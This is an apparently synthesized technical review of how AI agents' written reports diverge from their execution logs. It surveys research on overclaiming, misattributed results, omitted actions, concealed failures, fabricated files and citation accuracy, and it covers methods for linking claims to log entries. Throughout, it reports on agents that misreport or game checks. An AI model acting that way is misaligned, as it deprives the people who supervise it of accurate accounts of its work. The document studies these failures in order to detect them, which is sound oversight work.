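# Checking AI agents' written reports against their execution logs

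## Agent reports, execution logs and the gap between them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions (opening a file, running a command, searching the web) and using the results to choose the next action. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, reads that text, performs the actions it specifies and returns the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Each request for an action is called a tool call. At the end of a long task, the agent usually writes a final report on what it did and found for the person who set the task.

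The harness keeps an execution log, the ordered record of the agent's tool calls, their inputs and their results. Each recorded event is a log entry, which other documents can refer to by an identifier, often just a number. Researchers also call the log a trace, a transcript or a trajectory, but sometimes use these terms more broadly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, also includes retrieved documents, memory operations, messages between agents and the final response.

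Software writes a log entry when an event happens. The model writes the report the way it writes any other text, and nothing in that process makes the report match the log. An agent can therefore report a test it never ran. A program can compare the report with the log after the run. In the most thorough designs, the agent must attach log entries to its statements, and automated checks test whether the entries support the statements and whether the report omits anything important.

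### Why supervisors read the report

Logs are long and mostly dull. Wang, Wen and colleagues discuss a released log from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The failed run lasted 22 minutes, and its log contains 201 events. Only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and a supervisor would have to find those two events among the rest. Wang, Wen and colleagues excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters from their own study because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass".

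*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task, come back to a report, and use change summaries to decide what to review. In vibe coding, they barely review the code. Agents read the reports too, because an agent that resumes the work in a new session starts without the earlier context and relies on notes about what came before. If the first reader misses a false claim, it may never be checked again, since whoever continues the work starts from the report.

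Logs are worth checking because they often contain evidence that an agent was wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, and in 72% of them the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so these percentages are approximate. A text search of the raw logs, which needed no annotator, found that a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One. The harness then sent out a final answer that no agent had written, and someone reading only the answer could not tell.

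### An invented example

Suppose an agent has to review the 40 files of a small web service, fix a bug in it and report back. Its log includes the following.

| Log entry | Event |
|---|---|
| various | The agent opens 31 of the 40 files |
| 12 | A search for credentials in one folder out of five finds no match |
| 61 | A benchmark on the staging server gives a response time of 148 ms |
| 64 | A benchmark on the production server gives a response time of 171 ms |
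| 88 | 120 of 120 tests pass |
| 93 | The agent edits the code again; no test run follows |
| 97 | The agent deletes a cache directory |

Staging is a rehearsal copy of the service, and production is the live version that customers use. Hard-coded credentials are passwords or keys that a programmer has typed directly into the code, where anyone with access to the files can find them. The agent's report makes five claims:

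1. All 40 files were reviewed.
2. All tests pass.
3. There are no hard-coded credentials.
4. The production response time is 148 ms.
5. The on-call engineer was notified.

The report has no line about the cache directory, and the log has no entry for a message to any engineer.

A claim is the smallest statement in a report that can be true or false by itself, so a sentence that covers both the files and the tests contains two claims. A citation points from a claim to the log entries that the agent offers as evidence; for example, the agent might cite "entry 88" for the claim about tests. The cited entries support a claim if they are enough to establish it, which is a stricter requirement than relevance. Entry 61 is presumably the source of the 148 ms figure, but it records a measurement from the staging server and so cannot establish anything about production. Wang, Zhang and colleagues make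 the same distinction more generally, separating the steps of a run that influence a conclusion from the evidence that supports it.

Reconciliation, a term borrowed from bookkeeping, means comparing the report and the log in both directions. In one pass, the checker looks for the log entries that should support each claim in the report. In the other, the checker searches the log for events the agent left out of the report that a reader would want to know about.

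### What is wrong with each claim

The claim to have reviewed all 40 files is an overclaim, a report of an action or a degree of completion that the agent's own log contradicts. The log shows that the agent examined 31 of the 40 files, so its coverage, the share of the requested material it examined, was 77.5%. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 disputed claims from real coding sessions into eleven subtypes. In the largest, with 110 claims, the agent said the work was complete when some required part was missing or still wrong. In one case, an agent had to put dropdown menus on a page. It updated one form and announced "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a benchmark built around false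 claims of complete review.

The reported message to the on-call engineer is also an overclaim, a fabricated action with no log entry. A missing entry contradicts a claim only if the log is complete, meaning that the agent could not have sent a message without the harness recording it. Real cases tend to be less clear-cut than this invented one. In the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, one agent listed seven places where it said it had added a tooltip. For one of them, a button on a chart, it had written the supporting code but never made the tooltip appear.

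The reported response time is an example of misattribution, which means reporting a real value from the log as the result of the wrong run, metric or experiment. Misattribution is hard to catch by eye because a search of the log for "148" finds a match. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The healthy result came from an older version of the code, and the new version had not yet started. An agent that writes up dozens of experiments in a research paper has many more chances to make the same mistake.

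The agent had good evidence for "all tests pass", but that evidence went stale when the agent edited the code at entry 93. Nobody knows whether the tests pass on the version the user receives, so the claim is unsupported rather than contradicted. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction and caution that a gap in support does not by itself show a claim to be false. In one of their cases, which also involves timing, an agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a code base), but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix.

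The claim that the code contains no credentials is too broad, because the agent searched only one of the five folders. The log does not contradict the claim, since the other four folders may be clean, but a search of one folder cannot establish it. In practice, the gap between a report and its log often arises because the test conditions differ from the conditions of use. For example, one agent started a plugin in isolation, with a mock client in place of the real program. The plugin initialized in 19 ms and the agent assured the user that it "should start normally", but it hung the next time the user tried to start it.

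The report also omits the deletion of the cache directory. This omission doesn't make any claim in the report false, so a checker that works claim by claim will never find the deletion at entry 97. Yang and colleagues' taxonomy has no class for omissions because it covers only claims that a user disputed. They do warn that an evaluation that rewards only the absence of false claims will favor agents that leave things out.

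Their taxonomy also includes a class of faulty technical explanations, which does not appear in the web-service example. In 42 of the 339 claims, the agent either gave an incorrect rule about how a tool behaves or stated a cause with more certainty than its observations allowed. One agent blamed silent audio on a particular browser function, although nothing it had observed pointed to that function specifically. Log entries record what happened and in what order, so they can establish a cause only if the agent has run a check that distinguishes between the possible causes.

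### Overclaiming, factual error and lying

A factual error is a mismatch between a statement and the world, whereas an overclaim is a mismatch between the report and the log. Either can occur without the other. If the four unsearched folders happen to hold no credentials, the claim about credentials is true, but the log still doesn't support it. If the tests never exercise the faulty part of the service, an agent could accurately report 120 passes while the bug remained. Smyth and colleagues draw a similar distinction between overclaiming and hallucination. Researchers judge a hallucination against the model's input or knowledge of the world, but they judge an overclaim against tool records already in the agent's context. Overclaims are therefore easier to check, because the evidence is finite and available.

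A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends the hearer to accept it, so measuring lying requires finding out what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attempts this at scale. It separates accuracy, the correctness of a model's beliefs, from honesty, and reports that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. An execution log does not record belief or intent. The agent in the example may have swapped 148 for 171 to look better or may have picked up the wrong line by mistake, and the log would be identical in both cases. Smyth and colleagues therefore define overclaiming so that identifying it requires no inference about intent, and everything that follows about catching it applies to both mistakes and lies.

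Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, do use the language of deception, with "upward" for the relation of a subordinate to a superior, but their formal definition leaves the agent's motives out. Let g be the user's goal, τ the execution log and R the final report. A function Φ takes the goal together with either the report or the log, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

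Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Since Φ has only two values, the inequality holds only when the report indicates success and the log indicates failure. This makes the definition clear but too coarse to catch smaller errors. If the web-service agent did fix its bug, and Φ counts that as success, both sides equal 1 even though the report invented a notification and gave the wrong response time. Finding such errors requires checking each claim in the report against the log.

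Some logs do come close to showing that an agent knew its statement was unsupported. Guo and colleagues quote lines such as "Dose found: None", after which the agent gave its user a specific dose. Developers also test directly whether models will assert falsehoods. In a system card, a developer's document describing a model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows operators' instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. That result concerns lying, which need not involve any report of work.

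### Evidence from real agents

In April 2025 the research organization Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues cite it as one of the works confirming that agents claim actions they never took. According to them, OpenAI traced o3's false claims about its own actions to the graders in its training, which had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. This reduced the problem, but the later GPT-5.6 models still overclaimed often in Smyth and colleagues' tests.

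Impossible tasks are useful for measurement as well as for training. As *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains, if a task has no valid solution, any reported success is evidence of an unintended shortcut. Guo and colleagues applied this logic to 11 widely used models, using 200 tasks of five types. In three types, the agent had to read an attached file, but the reading tool was broken, the file did not contain the answer, or the file would not open and a decoy with a similar name was beside it. In the other two, the agent had to download a document, but it had no download tool or the document did not exist. A judge model then decided whether the agent had disclosed the problem. The rule was generous, since an agent that made up content counted as honest if it left any hint that the content was synthetic.

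With the broken reading tool, agents failed to report the failure in 62.5% of cases on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the file lacked the answer, the average was 76.4%. Agents answered from the decoy without saying so in 53.6% of cases. When the document did not exist, they wrote a fake one and saved it locally in 45.0% of cases. GPT-5 scored zero on the last measure because it consistently labeled such files as synthetic, but it concealed the failed download in 72.5% of the tasks that lacked only the tool.

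Changing the wording of the task reduced undisclosed failures but still left many. Removing the demand for a fixed answer format cut GLM-4.5's rate of undisclosed failures from 87.5% to 52.5%. An explicit instruction to report anomalies and not to guess cut the same model's rate from 77.5% to 30.0%, and Kimi-k2's from 83.3% to 50.0%. These are older models, and the experimenters deliberately blocked every task, so the figures describe what agents do once they are stuck and can't be used to estimate the share of ordinary reports that are false.

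The largest body of evidence on ordinary work comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026). In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, they analyzed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, looking for breakdowns that became visible when a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a validation pass kept 16,118. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine. Inaccurate self-reporting, mostly premature claims of success, completion or readiness, occurred in 22.58% of the validated episodes (roughly 3,600). It was more common in command-line sessions (26.66%), where developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work, than inside code editors (20.36%).

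Tang and colleagues also found that self-reporting problems make up a growing share of the episodes. However, the overall rate of breakdowns per user turn fell over the same period, so a larger share does not necessarily mean more false reports. The rise in share is also statistically significant only when the two kinds of session are pooled. The researchers suggest that training may reward working code and completion-oriented answers more readily than honest reporting, which is harder to measure, but they cannot test this with their data.

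A more basic limit is that the count includes only episodes in which the developer objected, so it misses false claims that the developer believed. In the web-service example, a developer might discover that the on-call engineer never got a message, but could easily never notice the deleted cache directory.

Yang and colleagues avoided this limit by drawing reports at random from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used, and comparing each report with the log that preceded it, whether or not anyone had complained. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained more than one. One researcher labeled the claims and another verified the labels, and they left claims unresolved when the evidence was not decisive. The sessions come from developers who agreed to publish their logs, so the percentage may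 not carry over to private code or other kinds of work. It is still the best estimate here of how often an everyday coding report contains a false or unsupported claim.

Developers now publish their own figures. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates to, without verifying them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding traffic. Anthropic reported that the earlier Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any previous model to keep quiet about flawed code.

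Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports how often models summarized their coding work dishonestly. According to Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed the card for engineering teams, the rate was 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The card also describes recurring failures in 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, highlights cases where the model skipped verification steps that would have taken almost no effort, or presented guesses as facts.

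Smyth and colleagues also tested Fable 5 on reviewing long collections of files, and it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 runs out of 100. This does not conflict with the 4.6% result, since the tasks and the scoring differ. But a supervisor who has seen only the 4.6% figure would have little basis for judging a report on a 40-file review.

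## What research on citations in generated text has found

Researchers began comparing agents' reports with execution logs only recently, but the methods they need come from older work on language models that answer questions and cite web pages or other documents as evidence. That work provides a definition of support, two standard measures and plenty of evidence of how citations go wrong.

### What counts as support

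*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gave the definition that later studies build on. A sentence is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies parts of a document collection as evidence for it, and if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to [the evidence], [the sentence]". The hearer interprets the sentence as of the time the system stated it.

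In the main example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". An annotator first has to restore the full meaning, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the release month (November 1968), so checking the answer also requires subtracting one date from the other. Their definition allows this, and it also allows a claim to combine evidence from several places. For example, three separate running times can support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* films last 558 minutes in total. They warn that people find such cases harder to judge.

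The time t matters for sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", and likewise for "all tests pass" in the web-service example, where the evidence was out of date. The definition doesn't cover whether P itself is accurate, which Rashkin and colleagues treat as a separate question.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. ALCE gives a system a question and a large collection of 100-word passages. The system has to find relevant passages, write an answer and cite up to three passages per sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

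Write sᵢ for the i-th sentence and Cᵢ for the set of passages it cites. A function φ(premise, hypothesis) returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning roughly that anyone who accepts the first must accept the second, and 0 otherwise. If a sentence cites several passages, the premise is all of them joined together. Then

recall(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(Cᵢ, sᵢ) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

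Citation recall is the average of this value over all sentences. For precision, ALCE needs a rule for spotting padding. A citation c is superfluous if it doesn't support the sentence alone and its removal changes nothing:

φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1.

Citation precision is the average score over all citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not superfluous. If two passages each support the sentence on their own, the citations to both score 1, because people often cite more than one source for an important point.

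Suppose the web-service agent cites its log and writes four sentences.

| Sentence | Cited entries | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 tests passed, but the code changed afterwards | 88, 93, 12 | 1 | 88, 93 |
| The production response time is 171 ms | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| There are no hard-coded credentials | 12 | 0 | none |
| The agent notified the on-call engineer | none | 0 | none |

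Entries 88 and 93 establish the first sentence only when taken together, so both count. Entry 12, the search for credentials, is not needed for that sentence, so it scores 0. It is relevant to the third sentence but covers only one of the five folders, so it scores 0 there too. Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%.

Neither measure tests whether an answer is useful. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying its top search result and citing it, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness. An agent's report could likewise score 100% on both citation measures without mentioning the deleted cache directory.

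### The 2023 audit of search engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, measured the same two quantities in four commercial search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Between late February and late March 2023, they put 1,450 queries to each engine, ranging from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The 34 human annotators applied the "according to" test to each sentence and its citations.

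On average across the engines, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The share of fully supported sentences was 11.1% for YouChat and 68.7% for perplexity.ai. Bing Chat had the highest share of citations that supported their sentence, at 89.5%.

The annotators also rated how useful each answer seemed, and the engines with lower citation precision got higher ratings (a correlation of −0.96, though across only four engines). Liu and colleagues suspect this is because copying from sources makes citations more precise but answers less useful. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution that its sources supported but that didn't answer the question.

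In the audit, Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences, even though a sentence may contain several claims, because they found no clear linguistic definition of a claim.

### Citation accuracy in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures range from 7% to 94%. Most are for deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. Coding agents work similarly when they go through many files and then write a summary.

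The highest figures come from the DeepResearch Bench benchmark. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on it ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The same paper cites a benchmark based on real use of Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% on citation quality. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports citation accuracy of 40–80% across the systems it audited.

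In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) help explain why such citations look better than they are. They had 14 models write cited reports, used a parser to extract every sentence-citation pair, and fetched the cited pages. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on the right topic, so a reader who clicked a link and skimmed the page would usually see nothing wrong. But the page supported the facts in the sentence in only 39% of cases for the weakest of these models and 77% for the strongest.

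They then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured the share of citations that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was 42 percentage points, while the scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. This is worrying for long agent runs, where 150 tool calls are not unusual, but the scoring may exaggerate it. The evaluator tests each citation alone, so a sentence that needs two sources fails twice, and reports that draw on more searches probably contain more such sentences. The parser also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. The two models differ so much that the size of the drop clearly depends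 on the model as well as the method.

Results at the low end come from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. Recall is a stricter measure than the accuracy of existing citations, because sentences that need a citation and have none also lower the score.

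In these systems, one agent searches, another writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report from the information they pass along. Hirsch and colleagues traced each faulty sentence to the agent that introduced the fault, and in AI-Q the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were inventions. In the rest, its material supported the sentence, but the citations were missing or incomplete, or had never existed for that material.

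Components that handled a single document were the most reliable. AI-Q's extracted snippets were faulty in 3.8% of cases, while the notes its researcher agent wrote from several documents were faulty in 70.8%. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the snippets instead of the notes, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 questions. Each recall figure has a standard error of about four points, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement.

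Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked intermediate steps as well as final reports. They tested six agents, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, on DeepHalluBench, their benchmark of 100 queries. Depending on the agent, between 9.8% and 15.1% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. For another 7.5% to 21.4%, the cited document did not support the claim but a different retrieved document did. Together, these errors affected 22% to 32% of claims. These are stress-test results, since Zhan and colleagues selected most of the queries because two other agents had handled them badly.

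In the same study, agents also drew mostly on what they had retrieved early in the run, even when later searches returned better material. An agent that wrote up a long coding session this way would tend to report early results that later ones had replaced.

### How automatic judges work

Hirsch and colleagues' human annotators needed about ten minutes per sentence, so nearly all the recent figures depend on automatic judges.

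ALCE uses an entailment model called TRUE, a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts labeled for whether one implies the other. TRUE serves as φ in the formulas. Gao and colleagues found that it matched human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. TRUE outputs only yes or no, so it misses partial support and gives lower precision scores than people do.

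Newer studies mostly give the sentence and the evidence to a general-purpose language model and ask whether the evidence supports the sentence. Hirsch and colleagues split this task into steps. Their judge first copies out every span of the input that supports the sentence, then tests whether those spans entail it, and then repeats the test with only the spans the sentence cites. On 50 sentences, the judge chose the same label as the human annotators 76% of the time. Its kappa of 0.62 was not far below the 0.71 between two humans working separately.

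Zhan and colleagues combine the two approaches, running an entailment model first and then a language model. Their checker was right on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, but on 87.3% in a test of scientific claims. Technical material seems harder to check, which matters for execution logs because they are technical too.

Automated judges are more accurate on averages than on individual claims. TRUE estimated the citation recall of one ChatGPT system at 75.3%, close to the human estimate of 74.7%, because its false positives and false negatives largely canceled out. Errors don't cancel out when a checker flags individual claims in a report, so if it is wrong about one claim in six, someone has to deal with each mistake.

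The judge's average score also drifts away from people's average score once a system optimizes for it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best recall according to TRUE. This raised recall by 8.6 points when TRUE scored it and by 4.6 points when people did. An agent that keeps rewriting its report until it passes a checker would probably show the same gap.

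Some researchers object to the yes-or-no test. Onweller and colleagues describe CiteEval, a 2025 benchmark, as going beyond entailment models by assessing citations in finer detail and against everything the system retrieved. A judge given only the cited passage cannot detect that the system also retrieved a better one, or one that contradicted it.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation can be correct even if the cited document did not influence what the model wrote. A model can produce "Berlin" as the capital of Germany from its training alone, then attach a retrieved document that happens to agree. The reader sees the same output as if the model had taken the answer from the document.

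Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Checkers of the kind described so far test only whether the document supports the statement.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by planting text in documents. They had Command-R+, a model built to answer with citations, respond to real search questions. They took a short cited phrase from each answer (usually two to four words, such as "Emperor penguin") and added it to a document the model had not cited for it. Then they asked the question again. The phrase alone gave no new information, so a citation to the altered document suggested that the model was choosing citations by matching words.

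When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was a random one, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

The 57% figure is how often planting a phrase in a document led the one model tested to cite that document. People often quote it as the share of citations that are unfaithful, and the paper's abstract encourages that reading, but a relevant document may be reasonable to cite even when a planted phrase prompted the citation. The result does show that matching words can be enough to produce a citation.

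A more direct test is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) did this in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* with a system from their own organization, and the answer changed to match the new value in all five cases. Five cases are too few to establish much, and the researchers did not complete the planned protocol.

For someone checking an agent's report, whether the cited evidence supports a claim matters more than whether the agent relied on it when writing. If an agent writes "all tests pass" out of habit and then finds a current test run that shows it, the claim is supported. But writing first and looking for evidence afterwards makes errors more likely. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which ChatGPT answered without seeing any passages and a program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. On one set of factual questions,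 citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%, although the answers were almost as accurate. An agent that chose log entries this way could easily cite a staging benchmark for a production figure.

### How much text one citation should cover

Citations to single sentences seem easiest to check, and many benchmarks require them or something close. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested how this requirement affects the citations. They divided documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, to answer questions and cite blocks. The models always saw the whole document, so only the numbering changed. Larger blocks contain more text, so the researchers compared only answer sentences whose citations covered similar amounts of text.

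Citations were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. At least one larger block size always gave a higher F1 than the smallest one available, and in 12 of 16 combinations of model and citation volume the best size was four to eight sentences. For Llama-70B, with citations covering 8 to 15 sentences, F1 rose from 0.372 with single sentences to 0.667 with blocks of eight. Answer accuracy hardly changed.

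Wang and colleagues offer two reasons. A sentence often depends on its neighbors, as when one names a person and the next describes what "he" did. Models also tend to find the right region of a document but not the exact sentence. With single-sentence blocks, in that same range, they cited about nine sentences per statement, and the judge rated only 30–39% of them relevant.

However, some of the gain may come from the scoring, because a block counts as relevant if any part of it is, so larger blocks pass more easily. Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not have this bias and usually falls when the blocks become very large. That shows that the largest blocks are not the best, but not how much of the improvement from one sentence to four is real. They also did not measure how long people take to check a citation, so the study doesn't show which size is best for a human reader.

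The best block size depended on the task. At least for Llama-70B, blocks of 16 sentences worked best for summaries of government reports, and blocks of four worked best for questions that combine two distant facts. This suggests citing enough of a log entry to show what its result refers to. For example, a reader can't interpret a line that reads "148 ms" without the command that names the staging server.

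### When the source is an execution log

In some ways a log is an easier source to check than the web, because web pages can go offline, while a log remains available if the harness keeps it. Hirsch and colleagues already use the log of a run to discard web addresses that an agent invented and to recover the text of pages it retrieved.

Structured records also allow exact checks. In *Towards Verifiable Generation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) had models cite facts from a database in three parts, such as a person, the relation "place of birth" and a city. A program could verify by exact match that a cited record existed, but it still needed an entailment model to test whether the record supported the sentence. Models could also mark a sentence as having no source in the database. An agent could use such a mark when explaining, for example, why it chose one fix over another, because the log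 may contain nothing to cite.

Logs are harder to check citations against than web pages. Web pages usually differ in topic, but a long run may produce thousands of machine-written entries that differ only in a file name or a timestamp. Web citations already pass topic checks easily, and almost any log citation would pass them. Log entries are also fragments of output rather than sentences, and the agreement figures for automatic judges come mostly from prose, so they may not apply to logs.

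The same value may also appear in a log with different meanings. For example, 120 may be a count of tests, a line number and a timeout in seconds. Command-R+ often cited a document merely because it contained the right words, and there are many more chances for that kind of match in a log.

Results in a log also go out of date within minutes. Ozturk and Aydiner note that a system can cite the right passage of a document that someone later overwrites. In a log, the entry stays the same while the thing it describes changes. Entry 88 will always show 120 passing tests, so a judge that reads only that entry will accept "all tests pass" even if that is no longer true. To catch the error, the checker has to look at entries the agent did not cite.

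Some claims concern the log as a whole. Citation recall lets a sentence draw on several sources together, but ALCE capped the number at three. A claim to have reviewed 40 files needs a list of those files and at least one log entry for each. A claim that the agent changed nothing outside the project folder is even harder to support with citations, because it depends on the absence of certain entries.

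## Linking each claim to the log entries behind it

Someone checking a report against a log first has to work out which entries belong to which claim. This takes four steps: splitting the report into claims, giving each log entry an identifier, attaching entries to claims, and storing the links. A mistake in any step carries over into the later checks, because a judge can only assess the claim and entries it receives, even if the claim is garbled or the entries are the wrong ones.

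### Splitting the report into claims

Suppose the web-service agent had written "I reviewed all 40 files and everything passes now." The sentence contains two claims, and the second can't be checked by itself because it's unclear what "everything" covers and which version of the code "now" refers to. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a method that uses a language model to turn such sentences into claims that can be understood on their own.

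Claimify works in three stages. The model first discards anything that nobody could verify. It then looks for ambiguity in what a word refers to ("they", "the policy", "next year") or in the grammar. For example, a sentence that credits AI with advances in energy and farming "at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made both advances, or that each made one. If most readers would agree on a reading once they had the context, the model rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. If not, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside, including any parts that were clear. In the last stage, the model splits the sentence into separate claims and puts any context it has inferred in brackets, so readers can see what it added.

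A checker can reasonably skip unclear sentences in a chatbot's answer, but skipping them in an agent's report is risky. An agent may write a vague sentence such as "I took care of the remaining issues" because it did not take care of them. The checker should list such sentences as unchecked instead of dropping them, or agents will pass more checks by writing less clearly.

It is also hard to know when to stop splitting claims. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, but also further, down to "California exists". They cite earlier work in which smaller claims did not consistently improve fact-checking, and they leave claim size out of their evaluation. For logs, a practical rule is to split a sentence when different entries would establish its parts. "All 120 tests pass" can remain one claim because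 a single test run is enough to check it.

Losing context does more damage than splitting too little. Metropolitansky and Larson test for lost context by gathering evidence for both a claim and a version of it with as much context as possible, then checking whether the verdicts differ. If the splitter turns "the production response time is 148 ms" into "the response time is 148 ms", entry 61 supports the shortened claim but not the original, so checking the shortened claim misses the misattribution. The evidence can be wrong even if the verdicts agree. In one of their examples, a splitter shortens a description of Stephen Miller as the architect of an immigration policy to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a search finds support in a page about a different Miller who designs buildings.

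*TriQua* (2026) deals with this by keeping each basic fact and its qualifiers together in one claim. Its quality check flags unresolved pronouns, relative times and places, and comparisons, unless the source had the same ambiguity. In an agent's report, the qualifiers to preserve are usually the environment, the version of the code and the set of files.

### Giving log entries stable identifiers

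An identifier has to refer to the same entry for the agent, the checker and anyone who reads the report later. The simplest approach is to number the entries. Inspect Scout, a tool for scanning agents' logs, does this for messages. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, one function labels the messages M1, M2 and so on before a model reads them, and another converts the labels in the model's output back into references to the original messages. When the software feeds a long log to the model in segments, the numbering continues from one segment to the next, so no two messages share a label.

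If a tool numbers messages when it displays the log, those numbers may change when somebody filters the log differently. An ID created with the event is safer. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, every tool call and every conversation turn has its own ID, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. *Hooks* also warns that the format of the saved transcript may change, so links that rely on a position in that file could break after an update.

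If a report cites lines 40 to 52 of a file and the agent later edits that file, those lines may contain different code, and nothing in the citation will show the change. A link to a file should record which version the agent read, along with the path and line numbers.

### Citing while writing

The easiest way to link claims to log entries is to have the agent cite the entries as it writes. Codex has done this since its launch in May 2025. Its system message (the standing instructions the model receives before any task), published in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), requires citations in the final response whenever the agent has browsed files or used the terminal. The agent can cite a range of lines in a file or in a numbered chunk of terminal output. It should cite terminal output for claims about test results and files for most other claims, and it may not cite comments on earlier pull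 requests.

These rules are sensible, but the message can only instruct the model to cite correct line numbers and relevant lines, and the model may fail to do either. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that, for generated text in general, citing in a single pass is efficient but depends on how precisely the model follows the prompt. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the harness records, links that a model or a person infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. They rate declared links, which include an agent's own citations, as the weakest.

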